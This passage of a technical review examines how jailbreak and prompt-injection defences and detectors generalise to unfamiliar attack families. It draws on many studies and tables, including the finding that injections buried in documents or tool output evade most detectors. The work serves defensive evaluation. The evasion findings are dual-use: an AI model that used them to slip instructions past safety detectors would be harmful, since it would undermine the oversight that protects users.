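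On OpenChat, the defence averages 89.4% on the attacks it was trained on and 92.7% on unseen attacks. The second average is higher because human-written jailbreaks lower the first, while the five relatives of GCG, which average 94.8%, raise the second. The gap is therefore not evidence that unfamiliar attacks are easier to resist. The 82.1% score on PAIR is the table's best guide to how well the defence resists a different type of attack, but it doesn't show how much of the shortfall comes from unfamiliarity, because no version of the defence was trained on PAIR for comparison.

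In the *HarmBench* table, R2D2 looks more robust when its average includes the attack it trained on, GCG, and similar attacks. Its average attack success rate is 18.9% over all 16 columns, but 31.4% without GCG and its six gradient-guided relatives. The original table doesn't mark GCG as R2D2's training attack, so a reader comparing R2D2's 5.5% in that column with Llama 2 7B Chat's 32.5% could easily miss this advantage. Against PAIR, R2D2 does worse than Llama 2, with a success rate of 48.0% compared with 9.3%.

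To avoid this problem, authors can mark the columns for attacks used in training, average the results on unseen attacks separately, and group attacks of the same type so that five similar searches do not count as five independent tests.

### Does more varied training help?

Mazeika and colleagues suggested that developers may have to train on several different attacks to get robustness that generalises. This is plausible, since R2D2's main failures were on attacks unlike GCG. But a defence trained on more varied attacks often also has more training examples or a better training method, and either can improve transfer on its own.

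In AttentionSwitch, going from 30 to 120 examples raised OpenChat's rejection of PAIR from 82.1% to 92.3%, although the examples came from the same three sources. But it also raised refusals of harmless prompts that sound harmful, from 10.1% to 13.0% across the five models.

The training method can matter even more. Obidov and colleagues trained five defences on the same 30 examples. The table gives percentages averaged over the five models.

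| Defence | Attacks rejected | Harmless prompts passed | Refusals of prompts that only sound harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 99.1 | 8.6 |
| AttentionSwitch | 96.6 | 97.7 | 10.1 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 96.1 | 24.6 | 81.6 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 95.6 | 67.6 | 32.7 |
| DDPO, which adds a learned signal at one layer | 96.0 | 91.2 | 12.2 |
| ASGuard, which rescales selected heads by fixed amounts | 79.5 | 97.8 | 11.7 |

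Fine-tuning the whole model is almost as good as AttentionSwitch if we look only at the first column. But the fine-tuned models passed only a quarter of harmless prompts. Four of the five also fell to about 24% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. A model this damaged will reject unfamiliar attacks along with most harmless prompts. Evaluations of hardened models therefore need to report how often they wrongly refuse prompts, just as evaluations of detectors need to report false-positive rates.

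The comparison between AttentionSwitch and ASGuard is more informative, because both pass about 98% of harmless prompts. They had the same training examples, yet their average rejection rates differ by 17 points. The researchers also tested AttentionSwitch with fixed multipliers instead of text-dependent ones, still choosing heads and multipliers together. On OpenChat, average rejection fell from 91.6% to 56.3%, while the share of harmless prompts passed fell by one point. These averages include attacks used in training, so they don't measure transfer alone, but variety in the training data can't explain the difference.

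Peng and colleagues found something similar with filters. After one example of each familiar strategy, a set of text-matching rules and the fine-tuned filter both reduced attacks using those strategies more than 15-fold. The rules lost much more of their effect than the filter did on the altered attacks. Both defences used the same examples, but a rule that matches particular wording stops working when the wording changes.

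Robustness can transfer even when the training data has almost no variety. In another test, Obidov and colleagues trained AttentionSwitch on 15 plain harmful requests and 15 harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks. The average rejection rate for PAIR attacks across the five models rose from 48.9% to 81.5%, even though PAIR refined its prompts against the defended models. The underlying models could already refuse harmful requests, and the training may have made them do so more readily in unfamiliar settings.

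*MixAT* (2025) provides some evidence for training on a variety of attacks. Attacks used in training can be discrete, changing the words of a prompt, or continuous, changing the numbers that represent those words inside the model. Continuous attacks are faster to generate but don't correspond to text that anyone could type. C-AdvIPO, one of the defences in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, trains on continuous attacks. *MixAT* reports that training on either kind alone limits generalisation and that combining them gives significantly more robust models.

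Training prompts also need to include more than published attack methods. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (2024) found that safety-trained models were vulnerable to prompts generated without any adversarial aim. A developer could train on all 34 attacks in the review by Xu and colleagues and still miss harmful requests that are just phrased differently.

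A direct test of whether variety in the training attacks improves transfer would keep the training method and the number of examples fixed. Researchers could train one copy of a model on 60 GCG prompts and another on 20 each from GCG, PAIR and human-written jailbreaks. They would then adjust both copies to refuse the same share of harmless prompts and test them on a multi-turn attack. If the second copy did better over repeated runs, neither the training method nor the number of examples could explain the difference.

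## How do detectors perform on attack families they were not trained on?

Detectors usually do worse on attack families they were not trained on, but the drop ranges from about one percentage point to more than 70. Scores on familiar attacks poorly predict how large it will be. Detectors of adversarial images have done better on unfamiliar attacks than detectors of malicious prompts or network intrusions, perhaps because the attacks used to test them are more alike.

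### Leaving out a whole dataset

Researchers usually test prompt detectors with cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. Fomin compared this with holding out one dataset at a time for testing, using 18 datasets of jailbreaks, injections, harmful requests and harmless text. His main detectors were linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations, using learned weights, and treat a high total as a sign of attack.

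On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. This means the chance that a random harmless prompt would outscore a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. AUROC fell by 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, 8.4 on Llama, and 15.4 and 16.5 on two smaller Qwen models. All four cross-validation scores were between 0.996 and 0.999, so a developer who looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer one model to another.

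Six of the datasets had official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on new prompts from a dataset included in training with accuracy when that dataset was left out. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Dataset | Share that are attacks (%) | Accuracy, familiar dataset (%) | Accuracy, dataset left out (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50 | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100 | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
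| qualifire | 40 | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0 | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| deepset | 37 | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30 | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the gaps between them are approximate. Enron is a collection of business emails that contains no attacks, so its entire drop in accuracy comes from false alarms. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of new Enron emails when trained on others from the collection, and 17.4% when trained without any. Leaving out a dataset can therefore reveal false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text as well as missed attacks of unfamiliar kinds.

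Part of the 8.4-point gap on Llama may come from how Fomin combined the results. He calculated the 0.912 by pooling scores from 17 separately trained probes (he had merged two of the datasets), and those probes may not score on the same scale. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, which suggests they don't. AUROC calculated within a single dataset avoids this problem, but it still varied widely, from 0.994 on safeguard to 0.655 on BIPIA.

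The pooled AUROC also makes detection look better than it would be for an operator. With the threshold set for 3% false positives on unfamiliar harmless datasets, the probe caught 60.4% of injections hidden in documents and 54.1% of attempts to extract a password. At 0.4% false positives, those rates fell to 20.5% and 11.5%.

Results on a single dataset can depend heavily on which language model the probe reads. InjecAgent contains injections planted in the output of an AI agent's tools. When it was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. A probe on a middle layer of the much larger Llama-3.3-70B caught only 28.7%, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

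Knowing the type of attack also doesn't help much in predicting which datasets will improve accuracy on which others. When Fomin left all three datasets of hidden injections out of training together, average accuracy on them was 61.6%, almost the same as the 62.3% when he left out one at a time. Training on the other two had apparently done little to help the probe with the third. Accuracy on one of them, LLMail, rose by 9.9 points when the other two were also left out.

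### Do dataset fingerprints explain the drop?

Fomin found that a probe could easily take the shortcut of recognising which dataset a prompt came from. He trained a classifier to name the dataset from the model's internal activity, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets.

That classifier read the output of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that converts a model's activity into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. To find features that worked only because a certain dataset was in the training data, Fomin defined a feature's retention as

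rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ ÷ wⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of feature j when the detector trains on every dataset, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full detector and 0.1 without the jayavibhav dataset, its retention is at most 0.05. A negative retention means the weight changed sign, so a feature that had indicated an attack came to indicate a harmless input.

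Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma. The Llama count depends a lot on the cut-off, ranging from 14% of the features at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were active much more often on attacks than on harmless prompts, so a developer who checked only for that difference would have kept them.

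Low retention does not prove that a feature is misleading, though. If only one dataset contains instructions planted in tool output, a feature that correctly detects them will lose most of its weight when that dataset is left out.

When Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features, average AUROC on the left-out mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. He therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features compensated for the ones he removed. This is plausible because the autoencoder has 131,072 features, and the dataset's identity is probably spread over many of them. The result shows that these 14 features alone don't cause the gap, but shortcuts in general still might.

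He also tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data. The table gives the change in overall performance on left-out datasets.

| Change to the training or the inputs | Effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise activity that lets a second classifier identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activity that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
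| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, but less strongly | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to closing the gap. Removing the 16 directions that identify the dataset raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry information about attacks.

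Fomin's explanation is that the features that identify a dataset partly overlap with the features that identify an attack. I expect this overlap whenever a dataset contains only attacks. Every InjecAgent prompt is an attack delivered through a tool, so nothing in the data separates "this came from InjecAgent" from "this is a tool-borne injection". Adding harmless tool outputs in the same format would separate them, but reweighting the existing prompts would not.

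### A grid for hidden injections

Fomin trains a probe on all the datasets except one and tests it on the one left out, so each left-out dataset has a single result. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* trains on one dataset at a time, which shows where transfer succeeds and where it fails. It compares three detectors on five language models.

Two of the detectors read the model's attention heads. For each head, they calculate a focus score:

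focus = attention on the user's instruction ÷ (attention on the instruction + attention on the data)

Attention Tracker, an existing method, relies on the assumption that an injection draws attention away from the user's instruction. It averages the scores of the heads whose focus on that instruction falls most clearly under attack. The paper's own method, AttnDA, uses every head, with weights that depend on how far the attack moves each head's average focus and how much that focus varies anyway. The third detector applies logistic regression to the activity in the model's last layer rather than using attention.

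Rows in the table are training datasets, and each cell is an AUROC averaged over the five models.

| Detector | Trained on | deepset | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | deepset | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| | AgentDojo | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| | InjecAgent | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| | LLMail-Inject | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| AttnDA | deepset | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
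| | AgentDojo | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| | InjecAgent | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| | LLMail-Inject | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Last-layer activity | deepset | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | AgentDojo | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| | InjecAgent | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| | LLMail-Inject | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.99 |

The last-layer detector has the highest diagonal average, 0.94, but the lowest off-diagonal average, 0.58, which is barely better than guessing. AttnDA averages 0.92 on the diagonal and 0.79 off it, while Attention Tracker averages 0.87 and 0.75. A developer who chose by diagonal scores would therefore pick the detector that performs worst on unfamiliar datasets.

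The AgentDojo column shows that AttnDA and Attention Tracker fail for different reasons. AttnDA scores between 0.62 and 0.65 on AgentDojo after training on other datasets but 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, so it lacked only the right training examples. Attention Tracker scores just 0.62 even after training on AgentDojo.

The focus scores suggest that Attention Tracker fails because it discards heads in which an attack raises the focus on the user's instruction, whereas AttnDA can use them. On one of the models, a small Qwen, AgentDojo attacks had this effect in 41.7% of heads. The weights AttnDA learned from AgentDojo also barely resembled those it learned from the other datasets.

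A detector that learns more detail from its training attacks can transfer worse to other attacks. On the same Qwen model, the researchers used AgentDojo to train versions of AttnDA that made different assumptions about how the attention heads vary together.

| What the detector estimates | AUROC on AgentDojo | Average AUROC on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Only how far each head's average moves | 0.83 | 0.60 |
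| Also how much each head varies (AttnDA) | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Also how heads in the same layer vary together | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| Also how all heads vary together | 0.92 | 0.62 |

The version with the highest diagonal score performs worst on other datasets. The simplest version also transfers poorly, so estimating as little as possible isn't a reliable rule either.

These figures are rough because the datasets are small. The AgentDojo subset has 51 examples for training and testing combined, and InjecAgent has 16 harmless examples. For AttnDA trained on AgentDojo, the 95% confidence interval for the score on InjecAgent runs from 0.72 to 0.91, and it does not include the uncertainty from training on so few examples. The difference between AttnDA and the last-layer detector is too large and consistent to be due to small datasets alone, but they could explain AttnDA's four-point average lead over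 Attention Tracker.

### Scores below chance

One cell in the last-layer grid, 0.44, is below the 0.5 expected from guessing. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower scores. The paper audits detectors that check whether text breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues used a simple detector of their own for much of the audit. It averages a language model's internal activity separately over examples that follow the rules and examples that break them, then scores new text by its position along the line between the two averages.

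The 11 datasets used to calibrate and test the detector were grouped into two families. Four concern compliance with regulations or professional codes, and seven concern harmful or toxic content. The families are defined by type of content rather than method of attack, but the test works the same way. When calibration and test examples came from the same dataset, AUROC averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.78 to 0.98.

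When the detector was calibrated on ten datasets and tested on the eleventh, the average AUROC fell to 0.73. A detector that only counted words did equally well. When a whole family was left out, performance was close to chance. Calibrating on compliance data gave an average AUROC of 0.552 on the safety datasets, and calibrating on safety data gave 0.476 on the compliance datasets.

The 0.476 average is close to chance because it combines results well above and well below chance. The detector calibrated on safety data scored 0.784 on OmniCompliance (a collection of regulatory cases), but 0.294 on a set of finance questions and 0.314 on a set of law questions. An AUROC of 0.294 means that the detector rated a random violation as more suspicious than a random compliant example only 29.4% of the time. This is more harmful than guessing, because an operator who blocked the texts it rated most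 suspicious would mostly block compliant ones.

A score this low also shows that the detector's scores do differ between the two classes, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its output would raise the AUROC to 0.706. But the operator would need labelled examples from the new family to know to reverse it, and could use those examples to recalibrate the detector instead. Scores can reverse like this if, for example, violations tend to be blunt requests in the calibration data but polished advice in the new data.

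The full 11-by-11 grid of datasets suggests that Sadhu and colleagues put OmniCompliance in the wrong family. At least for this detector, it seems to belong with the safety datasets rather than the compliance datasets. The paper reports that transfer holds within a family and collapses across families, but calibrating on OmniCompliance gives an average of only 0.49 on the other three compliance datasets, which all come from a benchmark called TRIDENT, and 0.64 on the safety datasets. Calibrating on the safety datasets gives an average of 0.74 on OmniCompliance. The three TRIDENT datasets average 0.80 on one another.

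When Sadhu and colleagues deleted the rule from the input on OmniCompliance, the detector's average AUROC changed from 0.952 to 0.955, so the detector wasn't comparing the case with the rule. They then wrote 200 sets of two rules and two cases in which neither the rule nor the case alone was enough to determine the answer. In one set, the first rule lets a bank run simplified checks on dormant accounts below $1,000 for individuals and $5,000 for institutions, and the second rule swaps these limits. Whether simplified checks are allowed on a $2,500 account depends on both the rule and the type of account.

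The detector scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on these sets, depending on the language model. A language model that reasoned step by step before answering scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets, so the task can be done. The researchers conclude that their detector picks up a general signal that something is wrong. That would help explain the uneven transfer, since such a signal carries over only where violations in the new data look wrong in the same way.

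### Thresholds and confidence on new kinds of attack

A detector can generally score attacks from an unfamiliar family above harmless prompts and still miss most of them, because operators choose the threshold before that family appears. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set one threshold for each of three published injection detectors and kept it for all later tests. Each threshold allowed 1% false positives on the 399 harmless prompts in the deepset collection, so it depended on about four prompts.

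The tests used injections typed directly as prompts, jailbreaks, and injections hidden in emails and tables. Some hidden injections inserted scams or misinformation, while others, called hijacks, gave the model harmless-sounding orders, such as to translate its answer or write it in code. Biswas added a fourth detector, the language model Qwen2.5-7B, which only had to classify each input as containing an injection or not. The table gives detection rates, with the false-positive rate on the matching harmless inputs in brackets.

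| Detector | Direct injections | Jailbreaks | Hidden scams and misinformation | Hidden hijacks | AUROC on hijacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 45.2% (1.0%) | 86.4% (1.3%) | 35.0% (39.7%) | 30.7% (39.7%) | 0.42 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 46.8% (1.0%) | 99.0% (16.6%) | 78.3% (14.5%) | 30.7% (14.5%) | 0.63 |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 16.3% (1.0%) | 91.7% (19.6%) | 10.0% (2.7%) | 3.3% (2.7%) | 0.59 |
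| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 68.8% (1.0%) | 91.9% (8.8%) | 53.3% (0.1%) | 19.5% (0.1%) | 0.91 |

This table compares finished detectors, so it has no diagonal. Biswas thinks jailbreaks are close to what the three published detectors were trained on, which would explain why those detectors catch most jailbreaks. All four detectors perform at or near their worst on hijacks.

On hijacks, ProtectAI-v2 and the judge fail for different reasons. ProtectAI-v2 flags a larger share of harmless documents than of hijacks, so no threshold would make it useful there. The judge ranks hijacks above harmless documents 91% of the time (an AUROC of 0.91), but it misses 80.5% of hijacks because its threshold is too strict, flagging only 0.1% of harmless documents. An operator could lower the threshold until the judge flagged 1% of ordinary emails and tables, which requires no examples of the new attack. This would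 catch more hijacks, though we can't tell from the AUROC how many more.

Biswas also measured how confident each detector was when it missed an attack. A detector's score p is supposed to be the probability that an input is an attack, and "severity" is the average of 1 − p over the missed attacks. Severity was between 0.99 and 1.00 in every test with enough misses to measure. The method largely guarantees this result, which Biswas treats as a central finding. The three published detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, and a missed attack is one that scores below the threshold, so their severity could not have been lower than 0.972.

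An operator can't treat these scores as probabilities. Calibration error, a common check, compares a detector's stated probabilities with how often it is right. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2 on hidden scams and misinformation, this error was 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over the attacks alone. There were 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so the attacks could have added at most about 0.07 to the overall error, even if the detector had given every attack a probability of zero.

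Biswas ran the hidden injections against two small language models with no other protection, and 41% succeeded against one model and 43% against the other. Injections that the detectors missed worked about as often as the ones they caught.

A further experiment suggests that the host document can hide an attack. ProtectAI-v2 gave harmlessly worded hijack instructions an average score of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 when they were inside a document. The instructions scored 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of ordinary text but 0.600 with 600 characters of meaningless padding, so length was not the reason. Prompt-Guard-2 gave these instructions low scores with or without a document, and seems to respond mainly to harmful wording.

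### Altered attacks are poor stand-ins for new families

New attacks are by definition hard to collect, so developers sometimes test on modified old ones instead. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested this substitute on network intrusion detectors. The original plan was to use the modified attacks to test how detectors handle new ones, and to use attack families left out of training only to check that the modified attacks behaved like new attacks. The modified attacks did not, and this mismatch became the subject of the paper.

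Zaro trained four detectors on summaries of network connections, such as the number, size and timing of packets. Two were neural networks, and the other two, a random forest and an XGBoost model, each combined many decision trees. Each detector's threshold was set for 1% false positives. To create the altered attacks, Zaro changed only the 42 features that an attacker could control, typically by a factor of up to about two, and searched for changes that would lower the detector's score. For the test on new families, Zaro retrained each detector six times, leaving out a different family each time, such as port scans or password guessing.

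| Detector | Known families, new examples (%) | Families left out of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0 | 76.2 |
| XGBoost | 100.0 | 40.2 |
| 1D-CNN (neural network) | 99.9 | 25.8 |
| FT-Transformer (neural network) | 99.9 | 22.8 |

Under the strongest alteration in the main comparison, detection of known attacks stayed between 90.9% and 99.7%, which was 24 to 72 points higher than detection of left-out families, depending on the detector. An altered attack stays close to the original, so this test is much closer to a diagonal cell than to an off-diagonal one.

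All four detectors catch nearly every attack once they have trained on its family, so the difficulty of the attacks can't explain the drop. The harmless traffic came from the same network throughout, so unfamiliar harmless traffic can't explain it either. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence about unfamiliar attacks than the prompt studies, where the harmless text often changed along with the attacks.

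The scores in the first column are near-perfect partly because connections from the same attack session appear in both the training and test data. Zaro repeated the experiment for three of the detectors, training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic, and the gaps were still 29, 61 and 62 points. On a second dataset, the gaps ranged from 16 to 68 points across all four detectors.

The random forest and XGBoost both caught 100.0% of known attacks, and altering the attacks barely affected either detector. But their detection rates differed by 36 percentage points on attack families left out of training. Neither the diagonal nor the test on altered attacks would have revealed this difference.

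### Better results on adversarial images

Some detectors of adversarial images have transferred much better, including Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector and, in a small test, NeuroTrace.

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect detection to transfer to unfamiliar attacks. Its detector compares the features that a classifier computes from an image with a copy of the image in which every pixel is rounded to a nearby prime number. A secret key determines whether each pixel is rounded up or down. With two digits of precision, a pixel value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the rounded value is 0.37 or 0.41. A slightly altered value of 0.385 gives the same result.

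An attack has to move the image a long way in the classifier's features to change its label, but it tends to move the rounded version much less. The detector finds the image's neighbours in both versions and calculates six measures of how much the two sets differ. A simple classifier then uses these measures to decide whether the image has been attacked.

Kaul and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions and for pixel changes of limited size, that attacked images produce a larger mismatch than clean ones. They also report consistently strong detection across a wide range of attacks and models. Rounding to four digits of precision hides changes of only up to about 0.0018, while the smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary image file is 0.0039. An attack will therefore usually change the rounded image too, so the argument depends on the two versions reacting differently.

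### Why do some detectors transfer better?

The image detectors may do better because they measure a shift in the classifier's features towards a wrong label, which every successful attack must cause, whichever algorithm it uses. A detector trained to recognise the odd text in GCG prompts lacks this advantage, because a jailbreak can work without such text.

A detector that measures an attack's effect can generalise across attack families only if the effect takes the same form in each one. Attention Tracker, for example, looks for a loss of attention to the user's instruction. It worked well on short prompts but failed on AgentDojo, where attention to the instruction increased in many heads.

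The image attacks may also be more alike. The tests of NeuroTrace and of Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector used attacks that make small changes to pixels and differ mainly in how they search for those changes. PGD and Square may differ less from each other than a typed injection does from one buried in an agent's tool output. If so, the image results are closer to Zaro's results on altered attacks than to the results on left-out families, and high scores in every cell of the grids would be unsurprising.

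The detector's design also matters. AttnDA and the last-layer detector were trained on the same data but differed by 21 points on attacks they were not trained on, and the random forest and XGBoost differed by 36 points on the same left-out families. Kaul and colleagues' final classifier learns from only six numbers, which limits how much it can memorise about any one attack.

To separate these explanations, researchers could train Kaul and colleagues' six-number detector and a large neural network on the same PGD images, then test both on Square, warping and fog, using the same harmless images and false-positive rate throughout. If both did well on Square but badly on warping and fog, the good results would probably be due to the similarity of the usual attacks. If only the six-number detector did well on warping and fog, the good results would be due to its design.

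## How should a matrix be read when two defences are compared?

The ranking of two defences can depend on which cells a reader averages. Suppose an operator is choosing between defence X, the invented detector that catches 97% to 99% of familiar attacks, and defence Y. Y's developers trained and tested three copies of it in the same way, on the same attacks and with the same 1% false-positive rate. In each cell below, X's detection rate comes first and Y's second.

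| | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 99 / 88 | 60 / 72 | 20 / 65 |
| Trained on B | 55 / 70 | 98 / 85 | 15 / 60 |
| Trained on C | 40 / 68 | 30 / 61 | 97 / 84 |

X wins all three diagonal cells and Y wins the other six.

| Summary | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal mean | 98 | 85.7 |
| Off-diagonal mean | 36.7 | 66 |
| Lowest cell | 15 | 60 |
| Mean of all nine cells | 57.1 | 72.6 |

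If a share w of the attacks comes from the family used in training, and the rest come equally from the other two, the expected detection rate is

w × diagonal mean + (1 − w) × off-diagonal mean

X does better only when w is above about 70%. An operator might see a share that high while most attackers are copying the same published jailbreak. But attackers control w, and they can switch to another family once X blocks one.

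### Averages over the whole matrix

The mean of all nine cells looks like a fair compromise, but it depends on how many families the researchers chose. A grid of k families has k² cells, of which k are on the diagonal, so

whole-matrix mean = (1/k) × diagonal mean + (1 − 1/k) × off-diagonal mean

In the mean of the whole matrix, the diagonal gets half the weight with two attack families and a tenth with ten. Suppose another detector, Z, has a diagonal mean of 80 and an off-diagonal mean of 45. With three families, X has a higher overall mean than Z, 57.1 to 56.7. If a fourth family is added and both detectors keep the same diagonal and off-diagonal means, Z has the higher overall mean, 53.8 to 52.0. It is better to report the diagonal and off-diagonal means separately.

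An operator will also install one trained copy of a detector, not the average of three. X's copy trained on A has the highest row mean, 59.7%, but catches only 20% of attacks in its worst family. The copy trained on C has a mean of 55.7% and catches at least 30% of every family. For Y, the copy trained on A has both the highest mean, 75%, and the highest minimum, 65%. An operator concerned about the worst case should therefore compare 30% for X with 65% for Y, rather than the 15% and 60% in the summary.

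### Attackers who can try every family

An attacker with one harmful request can write it as an A attack, a B attack and a C attack, and needs only one of them to get through. X trained on A misses 1% of A, 40% of B and 80% of C. The share of requests for which at least one version gets through, the combined miss rate, must satisfy

largest miss rate ≤ combined miss rate ≤ sum of the miss rates, or 100% if the sum is higher

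For X, this gives a range of 80% to 100%. The rate is 80% if X also misses the C version of every request whose A or B version it misses. It is 100% if X misses the B version of every request whose C version it catches. If the misses were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.60 × 0.20, or 88%.

Y trained on A misses 12%, 28% and 35%, so its combined miss rate is between 35% and 75%. The ranges for X and Y don't overlap, so Y is better against this attacker regardless of which requests each defence misses. When the ranges do overlap, testers need to know which versions of each request got through.

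*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports counts of this kind for two automated jailbreaks. One is a genetic search that recombines stock framing sentences around the request, much as AutoDAN does. In the other, an attacker language model rewrites its prompt after reading the target's reply. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran both against seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, using 100 harmful requests and three repetitions. The table gives attack success rates for three of the safeguards, with the "either" column calculated from the paper's counts.

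| Safeguard | Genetic search (%) | Attacker model (%) | Either (%) | Range allowed by the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 22.3 | 76.0 | 74.0–96.3 |
| Priming prompt, which encourages refusal | 75.0 | 7.3 | 75.7 | 75.0–82.3 |
| Aggregator, which takes a vote over altered copies of the prompt | 64.7 | 18.7 | 69.0 | 64.7–83.3 |
| Guard model, a separate classifier of prompts and responses | 3.0 | 19.3 | 21.3 | 19.3–22.3 |

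Of the seven defences, the guard model does best against the genetic search and the priming prompt does best against the attacker model. The guard model is far better against someone who can use both attacks, because the genetic search defeats the priming prompt three times in four.

The attacks in the columns are not equally hard to defend against. The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request and the attacker model only 24, which may be why the attacker model usually did worse. Trying fewer prompts can't explain why it did better against the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed's explanation is that the genetic search leaves a prompt that still looks like a jailbreak, while the attacker model rewords the request until it looks harmless.

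### Hard columns and weak rows

A cell can be low because the test family is hard to catch or because the training family is poor training material. X's off-diagonal cells average 47.5 in column A, 45 in column B and 17.5 in column C, so C is the hardest family for X to catch without training on it.

Rows are harder to compare because each row's average leaves out the diagonal cell, which is in a different column for each row. X's copies trained on B and on C both average 35% on unfamiliar families, but the average for the copy trained on C leaves out column C, the hardest one. A fair comparison of two rows uses only the columns where both copies face an unfamiliar family. In column A, the copy trained on B catches 55% and the copy trained on C catches 40%. In column B, the copy trained on A catches 60% and the copy trained on C catches 30%. C is therefore the worst family to train X on.

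Transfer between A and C also differs by direction in X's matrix. This is only partly because C is the harder family, since X also falls further below its own diagonal cell on C (77 points) than on A (59 points). Swapping the training and test families changes Y's results by at most three points, so the choice of training family matters less for an operator who picks Y.

The difficulty of detecting each attack family matters most when two papers test their defences on different families. Suppose one detector catches 45% of an unfamiliar family and another catches 60% of a different one. If the best detectors trained on those families catch 50% and 98% respectively, the shortfalls are 5 and 38 points, so the detector with the lower score has transferred better. Each score must be compared with that of the best available defence trained on the same family, as in the UAR score used with image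 classifiers. If a detector were compared with its own score on the family it was trained on (its diagonal cell), one that caught 20% of every family would show no shortfall.

A small shortfall doesn't mean good protection. The detector that catches 45% still misses more than half the attacks.

### Unequal false-positive rates

If Y flagged more harmless inputs than X, its advantage would be smaller once both flagged the same share. Suppose Y's threshold flagged 5% of harmless inputs and X's flagged 1%. If scores follow the normal distributions used earlier for the two-feature detector, lowering the threshold of X trained on A until it also flagged 5% would raise its detection of B from 60% to about 82%, and of C from 20% to about 44%. X would then beat Y on B, and Y's lead on C would shrink from 45 points to about 21.

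Setting both defences' thresholds for the same nominal false-positive rate doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Two of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested are linear probes, one reading a middle layer of the model and the other an early layer. They set both to block 1% of 805 ordinary instructions. On the 100 harmless prompts in JailbreakBench, the mid-layer probe blocked 26% and the early-layer probe 7%.

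The mid-layer probe also blocked 89% of plain harmful requests, compared with 21% for the early-layer probe. This lead is partly real, since the mid-layer probe's AUROC on the same benchmark was 0.933, against 0.643 for the early-layer probe. But the two probes had very different false-positive rates, so the gap in blocking rates probably overstates the mid-layer probe's advantage.

### Running both defences

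An operator who can't decide might install both X and Y and block anything that either one flags. If the two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of a family, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Trained on A and tested on C, X misses 80% and Y misses 35%. Together they would miss 28% if their misses were independent, and up to 35% if X missed everything that Y did, in which case adding X would achieve nothing on C. The pair would also flag up to 2% of harmless inputs. Under the same normal model, Y alone would miss only about 25% of C if its threshold allowed 2% false positives, so lowering Y's threshold could help more than adding X.

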